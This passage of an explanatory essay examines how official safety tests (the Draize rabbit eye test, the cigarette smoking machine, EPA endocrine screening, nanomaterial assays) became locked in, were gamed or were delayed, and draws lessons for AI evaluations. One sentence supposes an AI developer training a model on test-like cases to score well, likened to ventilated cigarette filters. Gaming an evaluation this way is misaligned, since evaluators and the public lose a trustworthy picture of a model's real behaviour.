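The test is fairly consistent at the two extremes and very inconsistent in between. After an irritant result, whether ordinary or mild, the most likely result of a repeat test is no hazard. The 94% in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because most chemicals don't irritate the eye and a test that always found no hazard would agree with itself perfectly. The figure for serious damage is based on only 46 substances. Some entries in the company files used results from similar chemicals, so not every "repeat" was an independent experiment. This probably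 inflated the agreement.

A different method suggests that the Draize test's results are less inconsistent. Adriaens, Barroso and colleagues (2013), in *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation*, took the scores of individual rabbits from old studies, grouped them by the class the chemical had received, and drew three rabbits at random 10,000 times. At least 11% of the simulated chemicals built from "serious damage" rabbits fell into the irritant class, and about 12% of those built from "irritant" rabbits needed no label. Almost none moved up a class. The simulation captures differences between rabbits but takes the original class as given, so it would not reveal whether a whole laboratory had graded too harshly or too leniently.

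The OECD revised Guideline 405 in 1987, 2002 and 2012, mostly to use fewer rabbits and cause them less pain. Laboratories now start with a single rabbit, rinse solids out after an hour instead of a day, and use anaesthetics and painkillers. They should also use accepted non-animal tests first, including one on cow corneas and one on chicken eyes from slaughterhouses. The scoring and the way the substance is applied changed little. Prinsen, who helped introduce tests on isolated eyes in the early 1980s, wrote with colleagues in 2017 that they had expected replacing the rabbit test to take several years and that it was still incomplete. In 2026 Karmaus and colleagues still included the rabbit test among the animal studies that new methods have to match.

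### How a test becomes locked in

Lock-in occurs when a test stays in use after better ones exist, because rules, data and habits depend on it. Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data rules, governments had to accept Guideline 401 studies for as long as the guideline existed, even after the OECD adopted alternatives. Governments could refuse new studies only after the OECD deleted the guideline, and a company that kept using the old method then risked having to repeat its studies.

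Even after deleting Guideline 401, the OECD kept accepting studies that had begun before the cut-off date, because companies often submit a study years after doing it. Rat data also shape the methods meant to replace tests on rats. Researchers used the data that Karmaus and colleagues had compiled to build computer models of acute toxicity, which predict the LD50 in rats. If rats are a poor guide to people for some group of chemicals, a model that reproduces the rat results perfectly will be a poor guide too.

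Classification schemes tie regulators to whatever the old test recorded. Adriaens and colleagues found that between 36% and 65% of the chemicals in the "serious damage" class, depending on the database, were there only because some effect remained on day 21. A test that uses a chicken eye from a slaughterhouse can't follow healing for three weeks, so it has to predict recovery indirectly. About a tenth of the class had lasting effects that spared the cornea, mostly mild redness or swelling. Adriaens and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether these chemicals belong in the class. Until regulators do, a new test that measures damage to the cornea will appear to miss them.

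Training adds a smaller burden. Graders have to learn what a score of 2 looks like, and officials have to learn how much weight to give a result. The OECD thought one year was long enough for laboratories and governments to learn the replacements for Guideline 401, which suggests that habit was not the main obstacle.

The replacements for Guideline 401 used the same kind of animal as the old test and sorted chemicals into the same classes, so regulators could switch without changing what they were measuring. Alternatives to the Draize eye test have neither advantage, and anyone proposing one has to show that cells or a dead animal's eye can stand in for a living rabbit. Public pressure can't explain the difference, because it was strong in both cases. In April 1980 the campaigner Henry Spira took out a full-page newspaper advertisement asking how many rabbits the cosmetics company Revlon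 blinded "for beauty's sake", and within a year Revlon had given $750,000 for research on alternatives.

### Judging a new test by the old one

Lock-in is hardest to undo when new tests are scored against the old test's results, as if those results were all correct. Suppose the old test sorts chemicals into "harmful" and "harmless" and is wrong about 15 in every 100. Even a perfect new test would then score only 85%, because it would disagree with the old test about those 15.

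It gets worse if a new test shares the old one's mistakes and adds some of its own. The table compares four invented tests.

| New test | Correct about people | Agreement with the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 85% |
| Makes few mistakes, unrelated to the old test's | 95% | about 82% |
| Copies the old test exactly | 85% | 100% |
| Copies the old test's 15 mistakes and makes 5 more | 80% | 95% |

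The figure for the second test is the share of cases where both tests are right plus the small share where both are wrong: 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815. If a regulator required 90% agreement, the two better tests would fail and the two worse ones would pass.

Prinsen and colleagues think the main obstacle to replacing the Draize test is its performance, together with its role as the "golden standard". *Count Your Days, Draize*, by the campaign group PETA, makes a similar complaint. Both have a stake in the alternatives, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. The arithmetic also doesn't show that any particular alternative was better. *Draize rabbit eye test compatibility with eye irritation thresholds in humans* recounts that a large 1997 comparison by Brantom and colleagues found no valid replacement among the many alternatives it examined. Some of them may have been poor tests,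 but it is hard to know which when they were judged against the rabbit test.

One remedy is to measure how often repeat runs of the old test agree. If its errors were random, two runs of a test that is right 85% of the time would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of chemicals. A perfect new test would agree with the rabbit test on 85%, more often than a second rabbit test would. Karmaus and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that nobody should expect a new method to be more precise than a repeat of the animal study. Adriaens and colleagues want the targets for new eye tests to allow for the rabbit test's variation, and they advise against using chemicals with inconsistent rabbit results as reference chemicals.

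These corrections deal only with random mistakes. Suppose that 15 of every 100 chemicals tested reliably irritate rabbits' eyes but don't harm human eyes. Repeated rabbit tests will give the same wrong answers for those 15, and a new test that perfectly predicts harm to people will agree with the rabbit test only 85% of the time. The OECD's 1981 guideline stated that rabbits are more sensitive than people to most eye irritants, so some mistakes of this kind are likely. Repeating the rabbit test can't reveal them. Finding them requires evidence from people, such as records of accidental splashes, or enough knowledge of how a chemical injures human tissue to tell which of two conflicting results is right.

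### The case for the old tests

None of this shows that governments were wrong to adopt these tests. The chemical industry grew quickly after the Second World War, exposing workers and consumers to many new substances, and for decades the Draize test was the only eye irritation test in use anywhere. Without it, regulators would have had to rely on companies' assurances or wait for injuries. In their 2026 review, Karmaus and colleagues also warn against treating variable results as proof that a test is invalid, since living things vary.

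Both tests are also much better at telling extremes apart than at sorting the cases in between. In the LD50 data, a chemical that one study placed above 2,000 milligrams per kilogram had only about a 1% chance of testing at 300 or below in another. A "serious damage" result in the Draize test is good grounds for a warning, because another test would find at least some irritation about nine times in ten. The OECD also acknowledged the doubts about human relevance in both guidelines.

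A common procedure also made the later criticism possible. Luechtefeld and colleagues could compare hundreds of repeated eye tests because laboratories had followed one guideline and reported results in similar terms. If each company had used its own method, nobody could have told whether two results differed because of the rabbits, the graders or the procedure.

This defence justifies using the tests for crude decisions while nothing better exists, but not the finer distinctions that regulators built on them, or the decades that passed before anyone checked those distinctions on a large scale. The 1971 study had already given the OECD reason to doubt that laboratories could grade moderate irritation consistently. The OECD could have acted on that doubt without giving up the test. When researchers merged the two irritant groups in later data, agreement between repeat tests for the combined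 group rose to 71% in one analysis and 88% in another. The European Union uses the single group, while the GHS still lets regulators split it.

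## What happened when a product could be designed to pass the test?

A poor test doesn't change how harmful a chemical is to the eye, but a manufacturer can change a product until it scores well. An AI developer could do this by training a model on cases that resemble the test. For decades, cigarette makers designed cigarettes to score well on a machine that measured tar and nicotine.

### The smoking machine

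In the 1950s, researchers found that smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer and that tobacco tar painted on the backs of mice could cause tumours. Many smokers quit, but most could not or would not. Health officials reasoned that cigarettes delivering less tar should cause less cancer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, wanted smokers to be able to compare brands. In March 1966 it told manufacturers they could state tar and nicotine figures if they measured them with the Cambridge Filter Method and made no health claims alongside them. The FTC published the method in 1967, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later adopted it as ISO 3308, according to *A proposed cigarette emissions topography protocol reflecting smokers' natural environment use behavior*.

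The machine draws a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. It stops at a fixed butt length, which for a filter cigarette is 3 millimetres beyond the paper wrapped round the filter. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), the main history of the test, traces the puff settings to tobacco industry researchers who chose them arbitrarily in 1936. Nearly all cigarettes at the time were unfiltered and similar in length and weight, so giving each the same puffs was a reasonable way to compare them.

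The FTC never intended the machine to imitate a person. The agency recalled in the Federal Register (2008) that no test known at the time could do that, and it thought uniform figures mattered more. It set no pass mark and did not require anyone to publish a figure, but customers rewarded low readings. By convention, cigarettes that measured 15 milligrams of tar or less were called "low tar", and companies put "light" and "ultra-light" into brand names. Many smokers switched to these brands to protect their health.

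### Holes in the filter

The average tar reading of American cigarettes, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. Average nicotine fell from 1.35 milligrams to 0.89.

Companies had many ways to lower a reading, some of which reduced the number of puffs the machine took. Treated paper made the tobacco burn faster between puffs, and a longer wrapper round the filter made the machine stop sooner, leaving tobacco that a person could still smoke. Between 1969 and 1974, the average number of puffs the machine took from 12 best-selling Canadian brands fell from 9.8 per cigarette to 8.8, while their tar reading fell from 22 milligrams to 19.

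Ventilated filters had a larger effect on the machine's reading. The manufacturer cuts small holes in the paper around the filter, and the machine's holder leaves them open, so air enters and dilutes the smoke. A smoker's lips or fingers easily cover the holes, and drawing harder also brings in more smoke and less air. By changing the size or number of holes, a company could lower the reading to whatever level it wanted.

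The table shows a hypothetical cigarette that gives 20 milligrams of tar when its holes are covered. It assumes that air entering through the holes only dilutes each puff.

| Air in each machine puff | Reading, holes open | Usual US label | Reading, holes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 mg | Regular | 20 mg |
| 50% | 10 mg | Light | 20 mg |
| 80% | 4 mg | Ultra-light | 20 mg |
| 95% | 1 mg | Ultra-light | 20 mg |

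In real cigarettes, ventilation reduces how much tobacco each puff burns, so the machine takes more puffs unless the maker also makes the cigarette burn faster.

Smokers were addicted to nicotine, so they had a strong reason to undo the dilution. People who switch to a weaker cigarette tend to take larger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply, block the holes or smoke more cigarettes. Researchers call this compensation. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so a smoker who restores the nicotine also restores the tar.

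The companies knew this. They had found that smokers abandoned brands that actually delivered less nicotine, so they designed cigarettes that produced low readings on the machine but still gave smokers a full dose. The National Cancer Institute cites a 1975 company memo on Marlboro and Marlboro Lights as evidence that smokers got the same tar and nicotine from light and regular cigarettes.

The tobacco itself was often no weaker either. The brands with the lowest nicotine readings, 0.1 milligrams, contained between 8.7 and 11.2 milligrams of nicotine per cigarette, compared with an average of 10.2 for American brands. Among the Canadian brands in the same study, Players Extra Light contained the most nicotine, at 18.3 milligrams, and Players Full Flavour contained the least, at 8.0.

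### The same brands under two methods

Canada's health ministry developed a harsher procedure, known as Health Canada Intense or Canadian Intense. *The influencing factors of health hazards of benzo[a]pyrene in cigarette mainstream smoke*, a study of one Beijing brand, used it alongside the ISO method and gives the settings of both. The intense method takes 55 millilitres every 30 seconds, with all the holes blocked so that no air enters through them. That is 110 millilitres a minute, compared with 35 under the ISO method.

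The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, tested cigarettes on sale in the Netherlands with the holes covered. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported tar readings up to 26 times "the official norm". The comparison is presumably with the same brand's ISO reading. It can't be with the European limit of 10 milligrams, because 26 times that is 260 milligrams, about 12 times the average American reading in 1968. The ratio is believable for the lightest brands, since covering the holes alone multiplies the reading by 20 in the last row of the table. The gap is much smaller for cigarettes in general. The campaign site behind TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) puts average emissions in actual use at two to three times the ISO figure.

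The ISO method can put brands in the wrong order, because a heavily ventilated brand's reading rises far more than an unventilated brand's. If every reading rose by the same factor, the ranking would still be correct, and a regulator could correct for the error by lowering the limit. Under the intense method, ventilation no longer lowers the reading. But that method does not copy a typical smoker, and manufacturers could still lower the reading by making the tobacco burn faster.

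### Did light cigarettes cause less disease?

In the late 1960s and 1970s, epidemiological studies in several populations found lower lung cancer risks among people who smoked filtered or lower-tar cigarettes. If the benefit was real, lung cancer deaths should have fallen as these brands took over the market. Instead, deaths among white American men rose until 1990, and deaths among women were still rising in 2001.

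Two large American Cancer Society studies, begun more than 20 years apart, showed the problem more clearly. Participants in the second smoked cigarettes with much lower tar readings, yet smokers' lung cancer risk was higher than in the first. Differences in how many cigarettes people smoked a day, or how many years they had smoked, did not explain the increase.

The National Cancer Institute's reviewers thought the earlier studies might have compared different kinds of people, because smokers who chose light brands for their health may also have been more likely to quit or cut down later. Adjusting for the number of cigarettes could also mislead. Suppose a man switches from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 25 light ones and takes in 80% as much smoke from each. His total intake hasn't changed, but a researcher who compares him with people smoking 25 regular cigarettes a day will find that he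 takes in 20% less, and may conclude that the light brand reduced his intake.

The Institute concluded that half a century of changes in cigarette design had no demonstrated benefit for public health. It found that people who switched brands by choice appeared to compensate completely for the lost nicotine, and that FTC readings gave smokers no meaningful information about their intake, even for comparing brands. It also warned that marketing light cigarettes might discourage smokers from reducing their risk by quitting.

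The finding about intake is stronger than the finding about disease. The reviewers placed the burden of proof on anyone claiming a benefit, and they acknowledged that lung cancer rates among younger people in Britain might mean different outcomes for smokers who had used only the newer cigarettes. But a smoker deciding whether to quit or switch in 2001 had no good reason to expect a light brand to help.

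### Withdrawing the American guidance

The FTC took 14 years to act on its doubts. In 1994 it joined a member of Congress in asking the National Cancer Institute to hold a conference on the test, and in 1997 it proposed changes. Cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing method, while health agencies asked for a delay so that scientists could first settle broader questions. In 1998 the FTC requested another review, which led to the 2001 report. It withdrew its guidance on 26 November 2008.

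All four major American manufacturers objected. They argued that smokers needed one uniform test until a better one was ready, and Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would choose its own method. This is a serious argument if the test at least ranks products correctly, but the FTC had concluded that these figures were likely to mislead people comparing brands. It also saw no agreement among scientists on a replacement and did not know when to expect one. Unlike the OECD, which had replacements ready when it deleted its original LD50 method, the FTC withdrew its support for the test without having a replacement.

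The FTC gave another reason that applies to any official test. It had warned people in a consumer alert not to trust the tar figures, but cigarette advertisements undermined that warning by describing the figures as measured "by FTC Method". After 2008, companies could still publish readings that were not misleading, but they could no longer suggest that the government endorsed the test.

### Europe keeps the ISO method

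The European Union required the ISO method in a 2001 directive and kept the requirement when it replaced that directive in 2014, six years after the FTC's withdrawal. The 2014 directive limits each cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, and requires manufacturers to measure all three by ISO standards. In the invented example above, only the unventilated cigarette would exceed the tar limit.

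In 2018 a Dutch charity, the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, asked the national product safety authority to enforce the limits for cigarettes as people actually smoke them. The authority refused, and a Rotterdam court referred the dispute to the EU's highest court as case C-160/20. The judges upheld the rule in February 2022 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Filter cigarettes*, 2022). They declined to weigh the studies the Rotterdam court had cited, because all of them appeared after the directive was adopted. Criticism of the method long predated the directive, but the judges decided the case on legal grounds and did not establish that the readings reflect what smokers inhale.

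The ruling still left the charity a way to challenge the test method. The ISO standards bound manufacturers but not the general public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. The Rotterdam court then decided that the method was inconsistent with the directive, since it did not account for smokers covering part of the filter. The authorities appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the charity on 21 April 2026. The court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that the charity could not rely on any other method because it had had access to the standards. The judges added that such standards must be free for people to consult.

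The case went back to a Dutch tribunal for a final decision. It is now up to EU lawmakers and the European Commission to change the method. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) points out that the Commission has the power to adapt it to new science. The Commission had planned to propose a revised directive in 2026. On 12 November, *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*, from Clearing the Air, an outlet critical of the plans, reported that a spokesperson would no longer commit to December. A day later, El Plural's *La reforma europea del tabaco provoca tensiones al más alto nivel* (2026) reported that the Commission's internal scrutiny body had questioned the scientific, economic and legal basis of the reform. The method is harder to change than the LD50 was because it is part of a statute.

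### How a measure loses its meaning

The dilution example can be written as a formula. If *T* is the tar a person would get from a cigarette with its holes covered, and *a* is the share of air in a machine puff, then

reading = *T*(1 − *a*).

When cigarettes had no ventilation, *a* was zero for every brand, and a lower reading meant less tar. Once low readings helped sell cigarettes, a manufacturer could lower its reading by either reducing *T* or raising *a*. Reducing *T* also reduced the nicotine and drove customers away, while raising *a* required only holes in the paper. As more companies added ventilation, differences between readings came to reflect differences in ventilation. Later surveys found little or no relationship between a brand's nicotine reading and its smokers' blood levels of cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine.

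This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to collapse when governments use them for control. Rewarding low readings is dangerous when a product has some feature that changes the reading but not the hazard, and the maker can adjust that feature more cheaply than it can reduce the hazard. The popular version of the law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too sweeping, because the reward does no damage if reducing the hazard is the cheapest way to get a low reading.

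A target can also draw effort away from hazards the test leaves out. Internal documents describe tobacco treatments that reduced carcinogens and filters that could remove particular poisons, but the companies never developed these into products with a proven benefit. The FTC test gave them little reason to, since it rewarded low tar and nicotine readings whatever else was in the smoke. Advertising a safer cigarette would also have meant admitting the existing ones were dangerous.

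Validating the machine in 1967 would not have prevented any of this. A study of the unventilated brands then on sale might well have found that the machine's readings tracked the tar people inhaled, but it could not have shown whether the same would be true of cigarettes that companies later designed around the test.

### What could regulators have known in 1967?

The FTC already knew that its machine did not smoke like a person. It also expected companies to exploit the figures, so it barred health claims beside them. The industry, at least, could also predict compensation, since one company recognised in a 1961 memo that smokers would try to keep up their nicotine intake. But health officials underestimated both the addiction and the manufacturers' skill at designing for the machine. According to Jon Leibowitz, an FTC commissioner writing in 2008, the companies never showed the agency their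 own research on what smokers took in.

It was much harder to predict how fully smokers would compensate. In laboratory studies, smokers who are switched to weaker cigarettes compensate considerably, and they compensate more as they get used to the new brand. Researchers could not measure compensation in people who had switched by choice until light brands had been on sale for some time. The effect on lung cancer took decades to appear, and the first studies suggested the wrong direction.

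The FTC could have discovered the problem with ventilated filters before the cancer statistics came in by requiring a second reading for each new design, with larger puffs and any holes covered. The equipment already existed, and a wide gap between the two readings would have shown that a brand's low figure depended on how the machine smoked it.

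## What happened when regulators waited for validated tests?

Governments made the LD50, the Draize test and the smoking machine official before examining them closely. In 1996 the US Congress asked for validation first. Researchers had found that some chemicals mimic or block hormones and can harm reproduction and development in fish and other wildlife. The U.S. Code's *Tolerances and exemptions for pesticide chemical residues* told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to screen all pesticides for oestrogen-like effects in people, "using appropriate validated test systems and other scientifically relevant information". It gave the agency two years to develop the programme and until August 1999 to start it.

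By 2021 EPA had put 52 chemicals through its validated screening tests, equal to about 4% of the pesticides then registered.

### Thirteen years to the first test order

EPA asked an advisory committee of industry, government, environmental and academic members to design the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program. The committee added male hormones, thyroid hormones, wildlife and chemicals other than pesticides to what Congress had required (EPA, 1998). It also proposed two tiers of testing. The first would test whether a chemical can interact with a hormone system. The second would use longer animal studies to determine whether the interaction does harm and at what dose.

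The first-tier tests had not been validated. *Failure to Launch* (Maffini and Vandenberg, 2022), a critical history of the programme, reports that in 1999 EPA promised to validate nine of them within two years. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in August 1999 over the missed deadline, and a 2001 settlement gave EPA until the end of 2003 to validate nearly all the first-tier tests. EPA finished in October 2009, which was five years and ten months late according to *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011), the first of two critical reports by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

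One of the slowest tests measured whether a chemical binds to the oestrogen receptor, the protein through which the hormone acts on a cell. EPA hoped to validate it from existing data. ICCVAM's *Overview of Projects* reports that EPA asked the committee in April 2000 to evaluate tests of this kind, and an expert panel found none adequately validated. EPA began a trial in several laboratories in August 2002 and expected to finish, including peer review, by October 2004. Some laboratories could not produce reasonable results, equipment failed and contracts ran into problems. In its progress reports to the environmental group, EPA repeatedly postponed the completion date, by 54 months in total, and the test was ready in April 2009.

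The finished set had 11 tests, five on cells or tissues and six on live animals. From October 2009 to February 2010, EPA ordered companies to run them on 67 chemicals. Cowles and Dix (2015), in *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*, counted 762 orders, 525 of them to makers of "inert" ingredients, the parts of a pesticide product that don't kill the pest. Most of those makers left the pesticide market instead of running the tests. Fifteen chemicals dropped out altogether, which left 52.

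In June 2015 EPA published the results and recommended second-tier tests for 18 of the 52. It planned a fish reproduction test for 13 chemicals, an amphibian growth test for five and a thyroid test in mammals for four, with some chemicals needing more than one.

### Six years with almost no testing

*EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2021) reports that by early 2021 EPA had ordered second-tier human health studies for two pesticides and no wildlife studies. EPA had published a second list of 109 chemicals in 2013 but had not ordered tests on any of them, although Congress had asked for 25 orders a year. One employee told the investigators that earlier leaders had instructed staff to treat the programme as if it had lost its funding, although Congress was still funding it.

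Managers had also reopened the 2015 results. They replaced the published rules for weighing the evidence with a new approach that no outside panel had reviewed, and applied it only to the 17 pesticides that staff had recommended for wildlife tests. Their draft concluded that none of them needed the tests. The Office of Inspector General warned that this could look biased. The new approach may have been better science, but because managers rechecked only the pesticides that had raised concern, they could remove pesticides from the list for testing but not add any.

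Farmworker and environmental groups sued in December 2022. The following October, EPA's plan to rebuild the programme appeared in the Federal Register as *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023). It put effects on people first and began with conventional pesticides, leaving inert ingredients, antimicrobials and most work on wildlife for later. EPA had adequate data on oestrogen and male hormones for 86 of 403 conventional pesticides. EPA (2023) sorted the rest into three groups: 30 that had shown hormonal activity in computer models, 126 that had not been modelled, and 161 that had shown no activity in the models.

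EPA planned to demand data on the first 30 in the spring of 2024. It sent demands for 24 of them that autumn, and the lawsuit ended in a settlement on 12 December, according to EPA (2025). The companies could supply new data, cite existing data or ask for a waiver. In August 2026, the first heading on the programme's main web page, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)*, still included the word "Rebuilding".

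### How much of the delay was due to validation?

In its reply to the 2011 report, EPA said that the unpredictable challenges of validation were the most important factor in the timetable, and that it had worked at least as fast as ICCVAM and the OECD. That is plausible, since a single OECD guideline usually takes three to eight years and EPA validated 11 tests in about ten. The mistake was the promise of two years, which EPA had based on the assumption that prevalidation and the main trials would each take at most one year. A manager admitted that programme staff did not understand the work involved until several years after the settlement.

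Some of the lost time had more ordinary causes. Managers told the Office of Inspector General that they had trouble hiring contractors and that some contractors could not do the work. EPA also postponed tasks it could have done during the trials. In 2004, it decided to wait until a year before validation would end to publish a draft list of chemicals, and it did not publish draft rules for interpreting the results until November 2010, a year after the first orders.

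EPA also did not use each test as it became ready. Reviewers had finished reviewing the Hershberger test, which detects effects on male hormones in rats, by September 2006, three years before EPA issued its first orders. Waiting for the full set made some sense, because a chemical that passes one test may still disrupt a different hormone. But a positive result on a single test would have been enough to justify a closer look.

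Validation of the first-tier tests accounts for at most 13 of the 30 years since the law passed. It does not explain why EPA ordered so little testing after 2015, when it had already named the second-tier tests it wanted. The main cause in those years was a lack of will at EPA. In its reply to the 2021 report, EPA acknowledged "efforts from previous OCSPP leadership to not fully implement" the programme. OCSPP is EPA's chemical safety office. New leaders have an incentive to blame their predecessors, but staff had told the investigators much the same.

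The effects of limited money are harder to separate from those of limited will. The programme received $86.6 million from 1999 to 2009, and its managers' explanations for that period focus more on complexity and contractors than on the size of the budget. Later, presidents repeatedly proposed eliminating its funding. In 2021 it had about four full-time staff, although its $7.5 million budget could have supported at least seven. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, commented on the programme's scaled-back 2023 plan. Its *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024) ties the scaling back to the work of choosing chemicals, demanding data and reviewing the data, which had overwhelmed the programme's resources.

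The watchdog's two reports contain little about disputes over what counts as an adverse effect. The programme's two-tier design postponed that question, because the first tier looks only for interaction with hormones and EPA hardly began the second. The argument after 2015 was about whether signs of interaction justified more tests. If the programme had moved faster, the harder question of what counts as an adverse effect might well have delayed it later.

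EPA's tests would have been slow even if they had been validated instantly. Screening the first 52 chemicals took from October 2009 to June 2015. At that rate, screening the 1,315 pesticides registered in 2020 one batch at a time would take more than 140 years. EPA could have ordered larger batches, but in 2023 it was still worried about overwhelming the testing laboratories.

### What the waiting bought

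The validation work did remove some unsuitable tests. EPA dropped one that used slices of testis after its advisers recommended stopping. It rejected another, which exposed animals in the womb and through their mother's milk, because a trial showed it was too complex and slow for screening. It also replaced a thyroid test on frogs with one that follows amphibians through metamorphosis. If EPA had made its original list official in 1999, companies might have spent years running tests that the agency later found unworkable.

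Other tests became international standards. The uterotrophic assay dates from the 1930s, according to PETA's *Screens and Tests*, and involves dosing about 18 female rats and weighing parts of their reproductive tracts. A chemical that acts like oestrogen makes the uterus heavier. The OECD adopted the assay as Guideline 440 in 2007, and added the Hershberger and amphibian metamorphosis tests in 2009 as Guidelines 441 and 231. Mutual Acceptance of Data now applies to all three.

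In June 2015 EPA announced that automated cell tests combined with a computer model could substitute for some of the 11 tests. Maffini and Vandenberg objected in 2022 that the new methods were not yet validated. By January 2023 EPA had accepted two models as validated alternatives to four of the 11, including the receptor binding test that had taken until 2009, and had used the models on more than 1,800 chemicals. It still had no such replacement for the thyroid tests.

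### Protection in the meantime

People had some protection during the wait, because EPA also reviews pesticides under a separate law. Companies have to submit animal studies of fertility, pregnancy, sexual maturation and organ damage, which can all reveal disrupted hormones. Between August 1999 and September 2009, EPA regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides on the basis of endocrine effects without using the screening programme. It based most of its safety calculations for the insecticide fipronil, for example, on thyroid damage.

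These reviews can also protect people indirectly. If a pesticide harms the liver at a lower dose than it disturbs hormones, a limit low enough to protect the liver will also protect against the hormonal effects. But EPA rarely explained whether its limits did this, so outsiders could not tell which pesticides it had checked for hormonal effects. According to the 2023 figures, 317 of the 403 conventional pesticides lacked adequate data on oestrogen and male hormones.

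Nobody knows how much harm the delay caused. The 2021 report cites a study in *The Lancet* that put the annual cost of endocrine-disrupting pesticides in the United States at $42 billion, but that covers all the harm from these pesticides, not just the harm due to the delay. Maffini and Vandenberg found that by 2022 the programme had identified no pesticide as an endocrine disruptor and had led to no restrictions. Its direct benefit to public health up to then was therefore close to zero, even if it had advanced the science of testing.

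### A duty to validate without an interim rule

Congress required EPA to protect the public from any substance that the programme found to have an endocrine effect. It did not specify what should happen to pesticides still waiting for a test. They stayed on sale, and EPA kept registering new ones, so the total rose from about 890 in 1999 to 1,315 in 2020. The law did not penalise manufacturers for delays. When EPA missed a deadline, it usually faced a lawsuit or a complaint from Congress, and then a new deadline. EPA maintains that it met the 1999 deadline because it had begun the programme by then and the law sets no date for finishing it.

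The law's wording allowed for an interim rule, because it accepted "other scientifically relevant information" as well as validated tests. This could have included the reproduction studies that companies were already doing on rats. EPA adopted roughly this approach in 2023, when it decided that an acceptable reproduction study could replace the first-tier tests for oestrogen and male hormones. It could have announced a similar policy in 1998 and demanded a study wherever one was missing. As the new tests became available, it could have used positive results as a reason to investigate, without taking negative results as proof of safety.

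An interim rule would have had drawbacks. Unvalidated tests would have raised some false alarms, and companies would have had to pay for the follow-up studies. A temporary method can also become permanent, as the LD50 did, unless the rule has an expiry or review date. Without an interim rule, however, hundreds of pesticides stayed in use while EPA lacked the data to judge their effects on hormones. A law that accepted only validated AI evaluations would create the same gap if it let companies release models in the meantime without any other check.

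## What happened when tests for ordinary chemicals were applied to nanomaterials?

EPA spent 13 years preparing validated tests for hormonal effects before it ordered companies to run any. By contrast, regulators of nanomaterials already had official tests for most of the hazards that worried them, but toxicologists had designed those tests for other substances.

A nanomaterial consists of particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, and a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Manufacturers use nanomaterials in paints, cosmetics, food, clothing and batteries. The chemical may be familiar, such as the titanium dioxide in white paint. Whether an existing test still works on particles this small depends on the test's domain of applicability, meaning the range of substances for which it is valid. AI developers face a similar question when they apply an existing test to a new kind of system.

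### An uncertain dose

A soluble chemical stirred into a dish of cells usually reaches every cell at about the same concentration. Many nanomaterials hardly dissolve, and their particles stick together. A single nanoparticle is too light to settle much, but a clump can sink. Cells at the bottom of a dish may then receive far more than the average concentration, while an animal swimming above the sunken clumps may receive less.

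*Interlaboratory Evaluation of in Vitro Cytotoxicity and Inflammatory Responses to Engineered Nanomaterials* (Xia, Hamilton and colleagues, 2013) describes a titanium dioxide powder whose particles were about 24 nanometres across under an electron microscope. In water, where the particles clumped together, their average measured size was 209 nanometres. According to *25 years of research and regulation* (2025), a review whose contributors include European Commission and OECD staff, the amount of clumping depends on the particles' surface charge, how acidic or salty the liquid is, and how the technician mixes it.

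Particles can also partly dissolve during a test. In a day, 12% of the zinc oxide that Xia and colleagues tested dissolved in water, and about a third dissolved in the liquids they used to grow cells. Any harm to the cells could have come from the particles, the dissolved zinc or both.

Proteins also stick to the particles and form a layer called a corona, so a cell meets the proteins instead of the bare particle. In *Toward Achieving Harmonization in a Nanocytotoxicity Assay Measurement* (Elliott, Rösslein and colleagues, 2017), five laboratories exposed human lung cells to the same plastic nanoparticles with and without serum, the protein-rich part of blood. Without serum, 22.1 milligrams per litre halved the reading for living cells. With serum, it took 52.6 milligrams per litre, even though the exposure lasted 48 hours instead of 24. Coatings probably explain only part of this gap, because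 serum also made cadmium sulfate, a dissolved poison, look about a third less potent.

Even if a laboratory could control all of this, it would still have to choose a unit for the dose. Toxicologists normally use mass. But dividing a ball 1,000 nanometres across into balls of 50 nanometres would produce 8,000 particles with the same total mass and 20 times the surface area. If the harm comes from chemical reactions at the surface, two samples with the same mass could differ twentyfold in the dose that matters. *25 years of research and regulation* reports no settled answer on whether to measure the dose by mass, surface area or number of particles.

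A nanomaterial's shape can also affect its toxicity. Xia and colleagues tested titanium dioxide as two kinds of roughly round particle and as long, thin belts, and only the belts killed cells. A safety test on one form of a chemical may therefore reveal little about another form with the same formula.

### Nanotubes and the missing dye

The MTT assay is a common test of whether a substance kills cells. A technician adds a yellow dye called MTT, which living cells convert into purple crystals. The technician then dissolves the crystals and measures how much light the liquid absorbs. More living cells produce a higher reading. Under ISO 10993-5, an international standard for testing medical devices, a sample counts as toxic if its reading is below 70% of that for untreated cells.

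Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon with a large surface area. Many molecules stick to them, including the purple product of the MTT assay. When nanotubes pull this product out of the liquid, the liquid absorbs less light, just as it would if cells had died.

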